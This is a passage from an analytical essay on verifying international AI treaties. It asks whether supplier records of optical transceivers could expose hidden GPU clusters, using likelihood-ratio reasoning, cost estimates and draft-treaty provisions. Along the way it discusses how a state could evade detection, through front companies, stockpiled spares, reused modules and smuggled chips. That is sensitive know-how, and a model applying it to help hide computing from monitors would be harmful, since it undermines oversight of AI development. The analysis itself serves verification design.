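Shavit's rate may be too high for scattered sites. If an inspector could check only 100 modules a year, the programme would need 68 inspectors and cost about $24 million more, which is still affordable.

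Much smaller clusters would be harder to find. If 2% of honest modules were untraceable, detecting a hidden share of 0.1% would take 226,000 checks, and the inspectors alone would cost about $90 million at Shavit's rate. Even then, the result would be meaningless unless the monitor knew the untraceable share of honest modules to well within a tenth of a percentage point. The money would be better spent helping owners keep accurate records, because reducing that share to 0.5% would cut the number of checks to about 60,000.

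## What a suspicious purchase adds to other evidence

An alarm about transceivers does not prove that anyone has cheated. How seriously to take it depends on how likely a hidden cluster seemed beforehand, how often the test detects one, and how often it raises a false alarm.

### From 5% to 34%

Suppose a monitor initially puts the chance that a hidden cluster exists at 5%. The test catches half of such clusters and has a 5% false-alarm rate. Out of 10,000 years like this one, 500 would have a hidden cluster, and the alarm would sound in 250 of them. It would also sound in 475 of the 9,500 years without one. Only 250 of the 725 alarms would be correct, so an alarm raises the probability of a hidden cluster from 5% to about 34%.

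Finding no suspicious purchase changes the probability of a hidden cluster less than finding one does. The test would miss a hidden cluster in 250 years and correctly find nothing in another 9,025, so the probability of a hidden cluster after a negative result is 250 ÷ 9,275, or about 2.7%.

If the test caught only 10% of hidden clusters, it would give 50 true alarms and still 475 false ones. The probability of a hidden cluster would rise to about 9.5% after an alarm and fall only to 4.7% if there was no alarm.

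If 80 million modules are shipped a year and each GPU uses six, a comparison of shipments with installations that has a 1% error would catch about half of hidden clusters with 220,000 GPUs, but only a tenth of those with 48,000. So an alarm is much better evidence of a large cluster than of a small one.

The calculation is shorter with odds. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19, and an alarm multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

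likelihood ratio = chance of an alarm with a hidden cluster ÷ chance of an alarm without one.

The better test has a likelihood ratio of 10 (50% ÷ 5%), which raises the odds from 1 to 19 to 10 to 19, or a probability of 34%. The weaker test has a ratio of 2, which raises the odds to only 2 to 19, or 9.5%.

The starting figure of 5% is the weakest part of the calculation because nobody can measure it. An alarm from the better test would raise a trusting government's estimate of the chance of cheating from 1% to 9%, and a suspicious government's from 20% to 71%, so the two could agree on every number in the shipping records and still disagree about whether someone had cheated.

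### What each result would justify

A response makes sense if the expected benefit of being right outweighs the expected cost of being wrong. If a correct response brings a benefit *B* and a mistaken one does harm *C*, the probability of a hidden cluster should be at least

*C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

The ratios in this table are guesses, chosen to show how the required probability changes with the response.

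| Response | Harm if wrong, compared with benefit if right | Lowest probability that justifies it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for an explanation | 1/1,000 | 0.1% |
| Inspecting a site | 1/10 | 9% |
| Making a country pause its clusters | equal | 50% |
| Attacking a data center | 10 times | 91% |

On these guesses, 34% would justify questions and an inspection but not a pause. 9.5% would barely justify an inspection, so asking questions first would be sensible. At 2.7%, the monitor should carry on with routine checks but shouldn't declare the country clean, because the test would have missed half of the clusters it was meant to detect.

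Asking for an explanation can be quite informative. Suppose an honest company could account for the missing modules 90% of the time, while a cheat could invent a convincing account 30% of the time. If an alarm had already raised the probability of cheating to 34%, a failure to explain would raise it to 79%, and a good explanation would lower it to 15%. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI, a country has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. Five days may be enough to find one order but is very little time to trace modules through several resellers.

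Inspectors also need an address. The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected sites when there is credible information. A gap in the world total doesn't point to any site, but an order with a delivery address might.

### When a second alarm adds something

Suppose a second test, perhaps based on satellite images, also has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the two tests are independent, alarms from both multiply the odds of a hidden cluster by 100 and raise its probability from 5% to 84%. Independent here means that one test's result wouldn't help us predict the other's if we already knew whether a hidden cluster exists.

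Many pairs of signals fail this condition. If a module maker and its distributor both report the same strange order, the monitor still has only one piece of evidence, and the probability stays at 34%. False alarms can also share a cause. When cloud companies build more data centers, orders for chips, optics and transformers rise together and may set off three alarms about unexpected demand.

A signal is also weak evidence if it often appears without the suspected activity. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a prediction that delivery times for Chinese-made generators and transformers will "lengthen mysteriously", as a sign that China is diverting them to its own facilities. But delivery times also lengthen in any construction boom. If they lengthened in 90% of years with diversion and 80% of years without it, longer waits would raise a 5% estimated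 probability of diversion only to 5.6%. Late deliveries of transceivers are weak evidence for the same reason, since they have been normal for several years.

Misses can also share a cause, which is probably more dangerous. Suppose a monitor checks purchases of optics, chips and power equipment, and each check catches half of hidden clusters. If the checks are independent, at least one will catch 87.5% of clusters. But if a cheat buys everything through one front company, the monitor may either notice that company or miss all three purchases. Three checks would then catch no more clusters than one check would. If each check had a 5% false-alarm rate and none raised an alarm, treating them as independent would lower the probability of a hidden cluster to 0.8%, when it should be about 3%.

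Small size can also cause several detection methods to miss the same cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and have a lower public profile, so they leave less information behind. Their cooling equipment is also less distinctive, and their purchases are smaller. A monitor therefore can't assume that one method will catch a small cluster that another misses.

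A suspicious transceiver purchase is best combined with evidence that has completely different innocent explanations. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, studied whether a state could hide 100,000 H100e on the seabed. They think a state could do this but would be comparatively unlikely to choose it. One way to find such a site is to listen for the hum of its electrical transformers at 100 or 120 hertz. Wind farms, pumping stations and offshore platforms make the same hum, so the sound alone doesn't identify a data center. But a wind farm wouldn't need 600,000 transceivers. If the monitor could trace an unexplained order to a port near the hum, the two clues together would be much stronger evidence than either one.

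Avoiding one form of detection can also make another more likely. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds underwater to avoid satellites and then has to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, whose employees might talk. Splitting a transceiver order among a hundred front companies also involves more people who might talk.

### Where researchers put supplier records

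Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour tracking AI chips over searching for secret data centers, for three reasons:

1. Secret data centers may be too hard to find. A state could split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000, each drawing about 6 megawatts, or as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if this made training 30% more expensive, a state could afford it.
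2. Chips are closer to what the agreement regulates. More than 80% of data-center electricity goes to work other than AI, and some data centers run classified government networks that inspectors would have trouble entering.
3. The chip supply chain is narrow. Inspectors would have to watch fewer than 20 factories.

They still want agreements to monitor data-center construction. They think focusing on data centers may be enough for domestic rules, where the people being checked are less able to hide things.

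The comparison is between chips and buildings, so it doesn't settle whether transceivers are worth tracking. The first reason supports tracking any part that a cluster needs, wherever the cluster is. The other two are reasons against tracking transceivers, because ordinary data centers also use them and many more companies make them than make the chips.

Baker and colleagues describe six main layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. The layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues list information from data-center suppliers among 15 supplementary mechanisms, which they consider either very limited in scope or clearly possible to evade even when done well. They still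 think suppliers' public statements and private documents could help reveal hidden data centers, because a data center has many specialized components besides chips.

Suppliers can also contribute to the main layers. Baker and colleagues mention supplier staff among the people who could report a violation, and the MIRI draft explicitly protects suppliers who do. If a furniture company orders 60,000 transceivers, a report from an engineer at the module maker who finds the order suspicious may be more useful than the sales record.

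The MIRI draft's definition of AI hardware includes chips, networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment. The draft also requires countries to give a central technical body a register of every cluster above the 16-H100e limit, listing its location, chips and "associated interconnects", and to update it at least every 90 days. If that phrase covered individual transceivers, the register would provide much of the count of installed transceivers needed for a balance. But the rules on sales and transfers apply to chips and chip-making equipment, and inspectors would collect sales records from makers of chips and servers. A separate provision on production mentions "relevant hardware" and leaves its definition to an annex. Negotiators could add transceivers to that annex without changing the structure of the agreement.

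In their Oxford report, Harack and colleagues also build verification around chips, because chips are physical objects that AI depends on. Their survey of things a verifier can use has a section on electrical infrastructure but none on networking equipment. They expect methods that need no cooperation, such as satellite images and intelligence, to show only the broad outline of another state's activities, including its investment in computing and power. They stress that every verification tool is imperfect and that states will often have to combine several.

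Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals, including these four, into categories. Their tables have rows for chip registries, illegal chip trade and financial intelligence, but none for networking parts. The omission probably reflects a lack of attention more than a considered rejection, since they grouped similar policies together and wouldn't have given a passing mention of suppliers its own row.

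### Many weak traces

Another proposal is to copy anti-money-laundering checks, which combine details that mean little separately. Investigators would collect company registrations, customs records, building permits, requests for grid connections, job advertisements, water use and satellite images. They would link these in one network and look for groups of companies and places that resemble a hidden data center. Transceiver orders would be one more kind of record. Many of the other records are public in some countries, so a small group could start before any agreement existed.

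Weak traces can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose each trace is 1.5 times as likely with a hidden cluster as without one. Ten of them multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises a 5% probability to 75%. But if all ten follow from two underlying facts, such as a new company and a new building, they multiply the odds by only 1.5², or 2.25, and the probability rises to 11%.

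A legitimate data center would also leave all of these traces. They show that someone is building a data center, which is suspicious only if the owner hasn't declared it. The network would therefore be most useful alongside a register like MIRI's, because investigators could first exclude everything that belongs to a declared site.

### Why not just track the chips?

Anyone who can require companies to report transceiver sales could require them to report chip sales instead. Chips are also easier to track. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Owners have more reason to keep track of accelerators than transceivers, and a large purchase of accelerators has fewer innocent explanations.

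This objection is right about new chips from monitored factories. If a monitor can afford only one system, it should track the chips.

Transceiver checks are worth adding to chip tracking only if they can detect the optics of clusters whose chips went undetected. Suppose chip tracking catches 80% of hidden clusters, again with a 5% false-alarm rate, and finds nothing. The probability of a hidden cluster falls from 5% to 1.1%. If transceiver checks can catch half of the clusters that chip tracking misses, an alarm would raise the probability back to 10%, which is enough to justify questions and perhaps an inspection. If they can catch only a tenth, an alarm would raise it to 2.2%.

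#### Chips made at home

Baker notes that if a country truthfully reports every chip-making machine, its location and its output, there can be no secret production. A government that wanted a hidden cluster could break this chain by understating what a known factory makes. (Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory couldn't make frontier AI chips today, because it would have to be too large and complex.)

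The diverted chips would need a network, but a country that can make advanced chips can probably make transceivers and switches too, as China does. If its government can tell a chip factory to underreport, it can also tell a transceiver maker to do so.

If the domestic accelerators were weaker than Nvidia's, the owner would have to hide more modules. The optics would also be easier to detect if they depended on foreign parts, because a monitor could audit the suppliers. The monitor would lose that advantage if China made all the parts itself.

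#### Chips bought before tracking began

Smuggled and stockpiled chips are the stronger reason to monitor optics shipments, because tracking new production can't locate chips that left the factory years ago. Chips equivalent to hundreds of thousands of H100s have already reached China outside official channels.

If the owner has already connected those chips, they only need to buy spares. Teague and colleagues describe the same limit for their own method, which cannot detect cable-laying by satellite if a state lays the power cable for an underwater site before monitoring begins. An owner who planned ahead could also have stored transceivers next to the chips.

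The best chance of detection comes when a government gathers chips from many small owners after the agreement has started. Even then, it may buy fewer modules than the cluster's size suggests, because it can reuse old ones. Chips from standard two-layer clusters come with four modules each, and a three-layer network needs six. With reuse, the government has to buy only two per GPU, or 200,000 instead of 600,000 for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. This would triple the size of the smallest cluster detectable in a balance with a 1% error, to about 1.3 million GPUs.

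Unusual orders would also be hardest to recognize during the 120 days that the MIRI draft gives countries to move all their covered clusters into declared facilities. Honest owners would be moving smaller clusters into larger data centers, and many would need new switches and transceivers or would sell old ones. A cheater could gather smuggled chips during the same months.

Repairs provide a weaker but longer-lasting signal. Teague and colleagues cite a 54-day training run by Meta on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Most of these had nothing to do with transceivers, but technicians regularly have to clean and reseat transceivers, and some fail permanently. If 2% of 600,000 modules failed each year, the owner would need 12,000 replacements a year. At $450 to $1,000 each, a state could easily buy a five-year stock of spares in advance for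 $27 million to $60 million.

Optics are therefore more visible than chips mainly when a cheating government is poorly prepared or has to rebuild a network in a hurry. This happens because governments make mistakes and projects outgrow their plans. But a competent government that started a year early would have little trouble avoiding detection through either optics or chips.

### False alarms between rivals

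An alarm that raises the probability to 34% is false about two times out of three. Inside one company, a false alarm would waste some work, but between the United States and China, it means that one nuclear power has wrongly suspected the other of secretly building something both consider extremely dangerous.

More tests mean more of these incidents. The monitor could require two different kinds of evidence before accusing anyone, but it would then miss some real clusters.

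The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, but each one needs the consensus of an executive council. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either can block an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would be suspicious, but a country might also refuse because it thought the other side was using a weak statistical alarm to get inside a military data center.

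If the talks fail, the draft lets a country that has "credible evidence" of a violation take protective actions. These can include sabotage by cyberattack or military strikes on AI hardware, though only as a last resort. The draft doesn't specify how probable a violation must be. A gap in transceiver records should never by itself justify these actions, and it would be wise to say so in the agreement before any alarm is raised.

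Baker and colleagues suggest several steps short of an accusation. A permanent commission of experts could discuss ambiguous findings, as in some arms-control treaties. The monitor could then focus its usual checks on the company or site in question, and ask for more intrusive access only if doubt remained. A transceiver alarm fits well at the start of this process, when it could help the monitor decide, for example, which warehouses to sample or whose employees to interview. These choices do little harm if the alarm is false.

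### Who would see the orders

Anyone who judges whether an order is suspicious has to see its details, which can be sensitive. An order for 1.6T modules can reveal how many accelerators a company is about to connect, when they will be ready and roughly how it has designed its network. Competitors and investors would like to know this. Delivery addresses could also show a rival government which buildings to spy on or attack.

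A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that this kind of problem reinforces itself in AI agreements. Each additional assurance may expose valuable information, while attempts to limit the exposure leave doubts, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more assurance. Better AI tools make it easier to detect violations, but they also make it easier to infer secrets from data collected for another purpose, so they don't solve the problem.

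Monitoring orders would quickly bring two requirements of the MIRI draft into conflict. Its technical body must protect commercial secrets, but it must also pass everything it receives to the United States and China without filtering. If the body received Google's and Huawei's transceiver orders, the Chinese government would see Google's and the American government would see Huawei's.

World totals expose much less, but they are the least useful for finding a particular buyer. Random sampling is a reasonable compromise, since the monitor learns the location of a few thousand modules instead of every customer's plans. A more ambitious option would adapt Harack and colleagues' proposal that states build a data center that both sides have inspected and trust to process secret information. Suppliers could send encrypted order records there, and a program could compare them with the register of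 declared clusters and release only the orders that didn't match. Most companies' plans would stay private, but the two governments would first have to agree on the program and on how large a mismatch it should report.
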